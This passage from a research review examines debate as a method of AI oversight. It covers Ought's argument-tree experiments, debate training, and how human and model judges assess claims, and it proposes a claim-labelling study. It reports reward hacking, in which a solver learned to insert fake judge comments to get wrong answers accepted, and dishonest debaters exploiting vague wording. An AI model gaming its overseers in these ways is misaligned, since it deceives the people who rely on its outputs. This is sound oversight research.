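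The people in Jain and colleagues' study could search the whole web, and no opponent was trying to mislead them. They still misjudged about a quarter of single sentences, so a short claim isn't necessarily easy to judge.

### Missing evidence

Ought examined the errors that occurred when the 25th percentile had to be above 50%. Its text lists nine false claims that passed, although its precision figure implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. Eight contained a step that was too complex, and most had both problems.

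One example was the false claim that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Ebert was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. None of the subclaims states that he was glad about its politics, although together they seem to add up to the root claim. The judges at the top of the tree missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation states that a piece of evidence is missing.

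People had the same difficulty in a larger, more recent study. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had altered some explanations and left others intact. Participants noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions of an important premise or step. Participants also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact explanations. They judged whole explanations rather than single steps, and some may have thought an omitted step was too obvious to mention.

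Park and colleagues gave six AI models the same task, and the models also did worst on omissions. The wording of the question made a large difference. Detection of omissions was 31% with a general question about errors, and rose to 79% with a question that described the possible types of error, without more false alarms. A question aimed at omissions raised it to 90%, but the model then reported errors in half of the intact explanations. Ought's judges only had to say how likely a claim was, so they might also have noticed more gaps if the question had mentioned them, though Park and colleagues did not test this with people.

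Models are better at detecting when all the relevant evidence is missing. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers gave model judges 300 claims with evidence collected for other claims. The judges should nearly always have declined to decide. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. The smaller model's verdict matched the official label in 27 of the 43 cases, so it may have been using information from its training. The gaps in Ought's trees were harder to notice because the judges had plenty of relevant evidence for all but one part of the claim.

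### Evidence that no short quotation can convey

Another of Ought's false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two genuine quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Ebert was using "kids" and "brats" for immature adults in their twenties, which was clear from the whole review, but someone who saw only the quotations could reasonably think he meant teenagers. In the general pattern Ought describes, the false claim appears more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole text.

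The second expert had 200 characters to correct this impression. Several remarks in the review suggest that the activists are not teenagers, including one that a member has graduated from college, but no short passage states it plainly. In some of Ought's other cases, a quotation of about 300 characters would have been enough, while in others the evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

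Bob is worse off here than in the ferry story, where he only had to find and quote the one passage that cancelled Alice's reading. Here the evidence against the claim is spread out, so there may be no single passage he can quote against it. The quotations do make the claim likely, so a more careful judge would do no better with them. The claim can't be verified from short quotations.

The honest side can make a fuller case in debates about hidden stories than Ought's experts could, because a debater can quote something new in each round and explain how the quotations fit together. In the activists case, an honest debater could quote the remark about the graduate, add two or three other hints, and say that the rest of the review gives the same impression. The dishonest debater could reply that the graduate is the one exception. Software can verify every quotation, but it can't verify a description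 of the rest of the review. The judge would have to decide which debater to believe about a text that only the debaters have read, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

The same problem can affect true claims. A review may spend two paragraphs describing a film in a way that shows it is good without ever saying so directly. Ought rejected 12 true claims under the settings it used for this analysis, and in six of them the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. In some of these cases, the judges may therefore have correctly rejected a bad argument for a true claim, which is another reason not to treat the false-rejection rate for trees as the judges' own error rate.

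A single genuine sentence from a text can mislead people. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, trained models to pick the sentence in an exam passage that best supported a given answer. People who saw only a question and its four possible answers chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. When people also saw the sentence that the most effective model had picked for that answer, they chose it 31.1% of the time. For right answers, the figure rose from 52.5% to 74.6%. A quote tool would have verified all of these sentences. People saw no sentence for any other answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much an opponent would have helped.

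Experimenters can tell a misleading selection of evidence from a mistake by the judge only if they record what the judge saw for each claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* for an automated fact-checker built on a small language model. In one test, the system wrongly reported that there was too little evidence to decide 34 claims that had a definite answer. The judge had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide 15 of these and gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules overturned those verdicts.

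One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly that. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". The system therefore got the claim wrong even though the judge had the right evidence and interpreted it correctly.

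### How far Ought's results reach

Ought describes its analysis as exploratory. The expert who argued for a claim had usually chosen it too, with instructions to pick claims that suited a small tree, so other claims about the reviews might be harder to judge. Some participants saw several steps of one tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded the judgments of people who said it had affected them. Of the 12 claims that were counted as true but rejected, five were not clearly true, which is a common problem with claims about a critic's opinions.

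The experiment also had no live opponent. The second expert prepared all the rebuttals in advance, using only quotations, and the first expert couldn't answer them. Debaters steer towards the claims they think will win, while Ought's judges assessed every step. The results therefore can't show whether an honest debater would have led the judge to the faulty step, or a dishonest one would have led the judge away from it.

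Ought planned further experiments with larger trees and with rebuttals that could contain their own claims. Owain Evans (2020) announced the results so far in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments.

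### Training debaters on leaves labelled by a model

Ought's experts did not learn from the judges' decisions the way AI debaters would. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train their debaters, using prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed this form of debate so that nobody has to find a hidden flaw. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards.

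Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct, which the prover broke into subclaims for the estimator to rate. When the debate reached a claim that seemed simple enough, much stronger commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked it several times and labelled it true or false by majority vote. That label determined the labels of the claims above it, and the training rewarded the prover and the estimator based on these labels.

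Guan and Hou used models to label the leaves because they assumed that anyone with basic reading comprehension could easily answer any question in QuALITY. That assumption is doubtful even for the questions, since about half are in the HARD subset, which most hurried readers got wrong. It is more doubtful for the leaves, which were claims a small model made during a debate. A reader who can answer a question about a story may still be unable to judge whether a vague or irrelevant statement about it is true.

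The training had little effect. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and the prover behaved almost exactly as before. The prover's rewards stayed mostly negative and, according to Guan and Hou, had little to do with whether its claims were correct. In a sample debate by a 3-billion-parameter version, the first subclaim did not represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the leaf was not directly related to that subclaim. The estimator put every subclaim at close to 50%, even though it could consult the whole story.

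When subclaims drift like this, even a judge who labels every leaf correctly is of little use. Suppose the original claim is that Ines burnt the ledger to protect her brother, and the debate ends with a leaf about the colour of the ferry. The judge can label that leaf correctly, but the label is not evidence for or against the claim about Ines. When it is passed back up the tree, training rewards or penalises both debaters more or less at random.

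The accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret for a related reason. If all the labels were right, the estimator was wrong about 40% of the time. But if 40% of the labels were wrong, a perfect estimator would also have scored 0.6. Guan and Hou don't report comparing the labels with people's judgments, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error came from each source. The sample debate suggests that at least some of it came from the estimator.

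A majority vote among strong models doesn't guarantee good labels either, especially when the evidence is mixed, as it often is for a character's motives. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave model judges 150 real-world claims with mixed evidence and included "conflicting" among the possible verdicts. Four recent models still judged the claim supported or refuted in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, and a panel of three judges did so by majority vote in 18.7%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but made an exception for people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel read both parts and judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

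Guan and Hou conclude that the main problem was that the theory's incentives don't turn into something models can learn through this kind of training, rather than the size of their models. Their evidence is thin. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement, but the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. They also kept the debates shallow to save computing time. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment can't show what a prover that had learned to win would do.

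The noisy labels are more relevant to human judges. The models that labelled the leaves were far more capable than the debaters, so a stronger labeller was not enough to make the leaves reliable. But a small prover wrote those leaves, and a better one might have written leaves clear enough for the same models to label well. The experiment shows that a debate can end without reaching a claim worth judging, but not how often this would happen with capable debaters.

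Guan and Hou recommend that future work check the leaf claims before training anything. Researchers would start with a small set of leaf claims whose truth a program can determine, such as whether a passage contains certain words, and continue only once the labels were stable. They would then measure how well subclaims match the claims above them, keep only those that match well, and train the estimator on these until its probabilities were reliable. Next they would test whether restricting subclaims to a few fixed types, such as "this quotation supports that claim", helps. They would train both debaters together only after these steps, and would leave deliberately hidden flaws until last.

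This order makes sense because bad labels at the leaves undermine everything that depends on them. But the leaves that a program can check are mostly quotation claims, which were not the difficult ones. A perfect score in the first stage would not show whether a judge can tell, for example, that the "kids" in a film review are adults.

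## Recent debates that show how judges reach their verdicts

Ought's judges saw claims one at a time and never read a debate. In several experiments from 2026, judges ruled on whole debates, and the researchers also recorded something about how the judges reached their verdicts. This gives more information than a count of correct verdicts, but the researchers didn't ask judges whether particular claims were true, so the results contain no error rates for the claims inside a debate.

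### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Elasky and colleagues chose tasks that the judge could see in full and whose answers a program could check. One set had 976 problems from programming contests, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. The other had 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

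A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of that model, the critic, can agree or disagree and argues for its view, so neither model has to defend a position it considers wrong. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the judge reads only what the proposer writes.

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have looked quite accurate. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1. It starts with a score for each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect":

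F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the label "incorrect", hits are wrong solutions the judge rejected, false alarms are correct solutions it rejected, and misses are wrong solutions it accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' scores. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 75%, but it scores 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. Another judge rejects 15 of the 25 wrong solutions and 5 of the 75 correct ones. Its accuracy is only ten points higher, at 85%, but its macro-F1 is 0.78.

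Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three, the share of wrong verdicts fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. When Qwen3.5-35B judged programs by the larger Qwen3.5-122B, it accepted about six in ten of the wrong programs after hearing only the proposer, and about a third after a debate. These false-acceptance rates cover only the claim at the top of the argument, that the whole program is correct.

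The gain depended heavily on the comparison. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for this Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With a judge as strong as the debaters, it fell to 3.3, and with both changes it was 1.9, which could be chance. The judge's score after a debate hardly changed across these four versions, but its score without a critic rose, which left less for the critic to add.

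Later speeches rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. So the gain can't have come from the process the 2018 theory describes, in which debaters narrow the argument over several rounds.

### Claims to check and testimony to repeat

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also had to treat the critic's statements as claims and check them against the problem, rather than summarise them as testimony and decide whom to believe.

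One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.) The proposer's program accepted any total from n upwards. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, found that they worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other node hangs directly from the top one. The judge worked out that three nodes must give at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. It then tried a lower total, which neither debater had tested, and saw the program fail.

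Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, had to assess a program that should print 1 when its input is 0 but prints 4. The critic correctly said that the program fails on this input, but wrongly said that it prints 0. Following the program's few lines by hand would have settled both claims. The judge instead drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for an input of 0 and correctly printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

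To find out how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, read judges' written verdicts and answer a fixed set of questions about each. It counted a verdict as verified if the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the code, deriving the puzzle's rule or constructing a counterexample. It counted a verdict as a shortcut if the judge had restated a debater's claim as though that were a check. For the programming problems, it read about 20 each of correct acceptances, wrong acceptances, correct rejections and wrong rejections. The table shows how often judges had done work of their own when their verdicts were correct.

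| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Verified, proposer only | Verified, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
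| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The fall from 82% to 31% is much too large to be sampling error. The exact percentages are less certain, because no person checked the reviewer's work and the researchers added categories partway through without having the reviewer reread earlier verdicts. The experiment also covered only five pairings. In the two where debate failed, the critic was no better than the unaided judge and the judge also checked less, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

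A bigger limitation for single claims is that the reviewer recorded only whether the judge tried to check something, not whether it checked correctly. In one debate, both debaters accurately described a correct program, but the judge rejected it because it thought one line would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above prevented this. The judge had instructions to verify the program independently, and the researchers suspect that such instructions encouraged it to invent a fault.

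The error rates also raise doubts about how much the checking achieved. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic objected to a correct program in 3.5% of debates, and the judge rejected a correct program in 3.4%. A judge that was good at testing objections should have dismissed many of the mistaken ones and ended up with a clearly lower rate. In all three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The researchers take this to mean that the judge absorbed the critic's better information. But a judge that adopted the critic's opinion and then wrote a verification to match would score about the same. Or the judge may have caught some of the critic's mistakes and added a similar number of its own. The published totals don't distinguish these possibilities.

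Judges can also check some claims correctly but miss the false one that the answer depends on. In at least 89% of the wrong acceptances that the reviewer read on the puzzles, the judge took the proposer's rule for granted and tested the answer only against that rule. One proposer claimed that the finished grid consisted of four copies of the starting grid, some of them flipped. The judge correctly confirmed, cell by cell, that several rows matched this pattern, but it never tested the pattern on the puzzle's worked examples, one of which contradicted it.

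Sometimes the official label is wrong. In earlier debates on another set of programming tasks, one task called for a series with an entry for every day in a range, explicitly including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten entries. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge accepted them, but the official test required nine, so the judge's verdict was counted as a mistake. Elasky and colleagues had models review all 1,140 tasks in that set, and the models flagged problems in 57% of them.

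### What training does to the judge

The debaters in those experiments had no practice against their judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by contrast, the solver and critic learned from a fixed, weaker judge's verdicts on thousands of mathematics solutions. The researchers tracked whether the judge stayed reliable using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

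When the solver trained without a critic, this correlation fell steadily while the solver's reward rose, because the solver was learning to get wrong answers accepted. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. The researchers consider this stability more useful than the two points the critic added to the solver's best accuracy. On questions without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

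The transcripts suggest how the judge went wrong. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop this habit, and the judge worked through both the solution and the critique step by step. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B did less work of its own once a critic had spoken. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes only an informal, partly automated review of its transcripts and does not report how often the judge's checks were correct.

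Most of the trained critic's objections either pointed to steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority, so this judge could apparently resist some bad objections. A deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words, was easily swayed by quotations the critic made up. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge considerably, and the solver's accuracy came close to what it had reached with the normal judge and no reply.

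Even so, the verdicts don't show what the judge thought of each objection, because it ruled only on the final answer. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem in trial debates about mathematics and left mathematics out of their main experiments. In one trial, the proposer's final number was right but depended on an unproved claim about which sequence gives the largest ratio. The critic identified this claim as important, then accepted it without a proof. This debate would count as a success in an experiment that scored only final answers.

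A side experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to testing whether a judge can recognise the truth when someone points it out. The researchers fixed the solver's solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A model that can learn to recognise a wrong solution may therefore still struggle to convince the judge that it is wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. The critic may also have explained the errors poorly, and the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations were poor or the judge couldn't follow good ones.

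The research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute for training that takes less compute, called best-of-N, on 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. In this method, a model writes many answers and the experimenters keep the ones the judge rates highest. On the programming questions, selecting solutions this way reduced accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the reduction. However, choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. This is some evidence against the idea that debate works because an opponent searches for the weakest point, although with so few questions the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

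The judge in these experiments gave a one-word verdict, so there was no reasoning to inspect. But Arcadia Alignment noticed a problem with how critics presented true claims. To save money, the experimenters had turned off the critics' private reasoning, so a critic would often announce several flaws, find that they weren't flaws, and only then identify a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust the critic. The earlier mistakes would matter to a judge that relied on the critic's testimony, but not to one that tested each claim separately.

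### The same evidence, argued differently

When a judge of a hidden-text debate gets the answer wrong, the judge may have misunderstood the evidence or may never have seen the passage that mattered. Comparing that judge with one who has read the whole text doesn't separate these explanations, because the two judges have different evidence. The experiment by Liu and colleagues separates them better. Its judges couldn't read the detective stories either, but every version of the debate about a story opened with the same account of the facts. The researchers changed how one side presented its case and left the other side's speeches exactly as they were. Since the evidence was nearly the same in every version, a difference in verdicts must come mostly from how the judges assessed it.

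The 8.6-point shift towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) is half the difference between two groups. When the researchers had altered the first speaker's case, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when they had altered the second speaker's. Among the 72 people who read an unaltered debate, 70.8% sided with the first speaker. Altering the first speaker's case therefore didn't raise that speaker's share of verdicts, and the whole shift came from altering the second speaker's case. The figure for unaltered debates comes from so few people that it could be off by about ten points either way. But the 8.6-point estimate assumes that the effect is equally strong for both speakers, and the raw figures give little support for that.

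The result is still good reason to think that some people's verdicts depended on something besides the evidence, but it doesn't show where they went wrong. They may have believed a false claim, or believed the same claims as everyone else and weighed them differently.

Judges also did badly on unaltered debates, where only about half of their verdicts were correct (calculated from the published figures), no better than guessing. The stories were hard because Liu and colleagues had chosen as the rival the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty. Accuracy across all versions ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest.

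Noticing a slanted argument didn't help people find the culprit. Of the 297 people who read an altered debate, 88 correctly identified the slanted argument. They chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but were about as likely to name the right culprit (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the researchers altered the truthful side's argument as often as the other side's. A judge who marks down a slanted argument will sometimes reject a true conclusion, and still has to work out whether the argument's claims are true.

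The reasons people wrote down show how two true claims can support different verdicts. In a story about a missing diamond necklace, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent guest had coat pockets big enough to hide the necklace. Of the people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right. Of those who gave other reasons, many of whom focused on the pockets, only 4 of 16 were right. A judge could correctly accept that there were heel marks and that the pockets were large, but still choose the wrong suspect by getting the sufficiency claim wrong. Relying on physical evidence did not always help, though. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on it were right in 12 of 19 cases, while people who gave other reasons were right in 31 of 41.

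### What judges believed beforehand

Carro and colleagues asked people for their opinions before and after the debate, so their results also show who changed their minds. Of the 507 people in their five experiments, 92 took part in the main test of debate. Of these 92, 38 chose the correct statement before the debate and 53 did afterwards. Nineteen people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so 34 of the 53 correct verdicts came from people who were already right before the debate.

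Consultancy produced nearly as many changes from wrong to right as debate did, but overall accuracy didn't improve. Of 80 people who questioned a single adviser, 16 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after a debate.

The improvement from debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the debate group started unusually low, doing worse than guessing, while the consultancy group began at 51%. A final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is also not clearly better than guessing.

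These judges probably didn't verify much. In one debate, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, one debater said that the United States had banned such flights, restricting an existing market, and cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other said that the government had merely funded research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Anyone with internet access could have confirmed in a minute that Concorde carried passengers, but the participants had agreed not to look anything up, so the judges had to decide which account sounded more plausible. The true side evidently had some advantage in sounding plausible, but the experiment can't show how much better the judges would have done if they could have checked that one fact.

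Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the supersonic debate, for instance, the second question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This is a sensible test of whether people learned an underlying fact or only remember which debater did better. Their accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, but chance could explain the difference.

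Most AI judges showed no comparable gain. Some had little room to improve, since several models were already right more than 85% of the time before reading anything. That doesn't explain the result for the small model Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates in which one side was always telling the truth. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further toward its assigned belief, with accuracy dropping from 13% to 8% when the belief was false and rising from 91% to 93% when it was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from a false belief, improving from 4% to 20%. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons, so these results may reflect how models follow conflicting instructions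 as much as how they assess claims.

Combining several people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues put participants into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than panels of three, which is what we would expect if copies of one model make the same systematic errors.

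Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in that study. People who had read a debate on the question they were answering gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 75. In the detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues used wrong answers that many readers already found convincing. If so, confidence is least reliable when a false claim seems obviously true, which is the kind of case a dishonest debater would look for.

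## How to measure a judge's accuracy on the claims in a debate

Several groups have released their transcripts, so researchers could still measure how well judges assess the claims in published debates. Michael and colleagues released their debates with the judge's probability after every turn, and Khan and colleagues released 6,476 human judgments with the debates that were judged. People who have read a story could label the claims debaters made about it as true or false. New judges who haven't read the story could then estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

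Nobody seems to have measured judges' accuracy on the individual claims in a debate yet, so this design is a proposal and its sample sizes are planning estimates. But its parts already exist, because researchers who check summaries, AI-written answers and mathematical proofs routinely split long texts into claims or steps and label each one.

Each claim needs its own label, because one rating for a whole text, like those Michael and colleagues' debaters gave, can hide errors in the text. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied summaries that people had labelled faithful to their sources. A summary should get this label only if every sentence is supported, but people often seemed to give it when only most sentences were. A reviewer checked 78 sentences that five AI models had all flagged in such summaries, and confirmed 61 as errors.

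### Finding the contested claims

Khan and colleagues' debates without judge interaction are the easiest to reuse with new judges. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge comments between rounds, so a new judge would see what the earlier one thought. Researchers could delete the earlier judge's probabilities, but if they also deleted the comments, the debaters' replies would often make no sense.

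The next step is to list the contested claims, those that one debater asserts and the other denies or could deny. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a tool called Claimify that could draft this list. It uses a language model to drop sentences that state no checkable fact, resolve ambiguous wording where the context allows, and split what remains into separate claims. It puts anything it infers from the context in brackets. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, the tool labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it.

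Tools that extract claims from a text rarely produce claims the text doesn't support. The source text supported 99% of the claims Claimify extracted, and the tool captured about 88% of the checkable information. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from AI-written answers and found one that misstated its source. Another 13, or 3.2%, could not be understood without the surrounding text.

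A claim can also seem complete but lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and wrongly call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore tested whether restoring the missing context changed a fact-checking system's verdict, and it did for about 12% of Claimify's claims. Some of these verdicts may have changed because the system searched separately for each version and got different results. The same test would work for debates. Someone who has read the story would label both the short claim and a fuller version, and the researchers would use the fuller version whenever the labels differed.

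Researchers should, however, leave a claim vague if the debater never made its meaning clear, because the judge had to deal with that vagueness. Dishonest debaters in the OpenAI physics debates used unclear wording to their advantage, and clarifying it would hide the tactic. *TriQua* (2026) separates references that the source text makes clear from those that are vague in the source too. If a debater writes "he uses it to switch places" and the transcript shows that "he" is Pashkov and "it" is an ambulance, researchers should fill in both.

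It is also unclear how finely to split claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed and finds no criterion that guarantees the pieces preserve the truth of the whole. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim that California banned plastic bags could be split until one piece is "California exists". Splitting can also remove the part in dispute. If "Ines burnt the ledger to protect her brother" is split into "Ines burnt the ledger" and "Ines wanted to protect her brother", the pieces leave out that she burnt it for that reason. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a checklist for whether the pieces still express the original relationship. A practical rule for debates is to stop splitting when an opponent could no longer deny one part of a claim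 while accepting the rest.

Extraction tools find what debaters wrote, but much of what a verdict depends on is never written down. The table sorts some claims from the human debate about Pashkov into the four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | Does a debater say it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The story contains the words "fat little Russian" | Yes, in a highlighted quote |
| Reading | The "fat little Russian" is Pashkov | Only after the judge asks |
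| Nothing cancels the reading | Nothing elsewhere in the story shows that someone else framed the Cubans | No |
| Sufficiency | These points make "scapegoat" a better answer than "trouble for the Americans" | Not directly |

For the last two kinds, the researchers have to write the claims themselves, in fixed wording so that they don't make some easier than others. Two people should sort the claims independently and report how often they agree. They should leave out claims about the debate itself, because a judge can check those without knowing anything about the story. For example, one debater says that the other has given no evidence linking the Cubans to the Americans.

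### Labelling the claims

At least three people should read each story and label the debate's claims about it true, false or undecidable, with a quotation or a short reason for each label. They shouldn't know the official answer or how the debate ended, because someone who knows that "scapegoat" is correct may be too quick to label any claim that supports it true.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, show that having people label claims is affordable. They hired people who had already read particular novels to label 3,158 claims from AI-written summaries. Each person took about 11 hours per book and was paid $200, which comes to roughly five and a half minutes per claim. At that rate, three readers could each label 250 claims in about 70 hours combined, not counting the time to read the stories. Labelling mathematics takes longer. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025),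 experts needed more than 500 hours to label 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to competition problems, or about 16 minutes per step.

A label of "undecidable" should come with a reason. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision tree that gives one label to sentences with several plausible meanings and another to sentences that are supported only with outside knowledge. For instance, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and a summary says that he won the Masters. To connect the two, a reader has to know that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences in the paper's AI-written summaries needed such knowledge.

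If a claim has no clear truth value, researchers can often turn it into a comparison, as the OpenAI team did. Readers might disagree about whether Ines is loyal but agree that loyalty explains the burnt ledger better than greed does. If they still disagree, researchers should keep the claim in the study and report it separately. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked up to five experts to find the earliest mistake in each mathematics solution, and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Discarding disputed items gives a benchmark cleaner labels, but in a study of debate it could remove the claims that dishonest debaters find most useful.

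The researchers should report how often the readers agreed before discussing the claims, corrected for chance. If two readers each label 80% of claims true, they will agree 68% of the time even if they pick which claims to call true at random. Agreement of 90% would then be about 0.69 after the correction. The readers can settle their disagreements afterwards, as two experts did in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) after separately grading 48 solutions.

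High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because readers can all miss the same error. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three people check every sentence in summaries of very short stories. The three checkers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, but other ways of checking the same summaries found errors they had missed. One summary said a man dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, when in the story he is luring a woman to her death to eat her heart. The results also depended on who checked the summaries. Workers from one hiring platform judged 97% of them faithful, workers from another 64%, and the researchers 45%.

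Subbiah and colleagues recommend combining several methods. In one of their methods, GPT-4 suggested possible errors for people to consider. This caught many errors that were hard to spot, but it also led people to accept some that weren't real. In a debate, the opponent's objections already provide suggestions of this kind. Readers could label each claim, then read the strongest objection to it and decide whether to change the label. The researchers should keep the labels from before and after, since a persuasive but mistaken objection could fool the readers as well as the judge.

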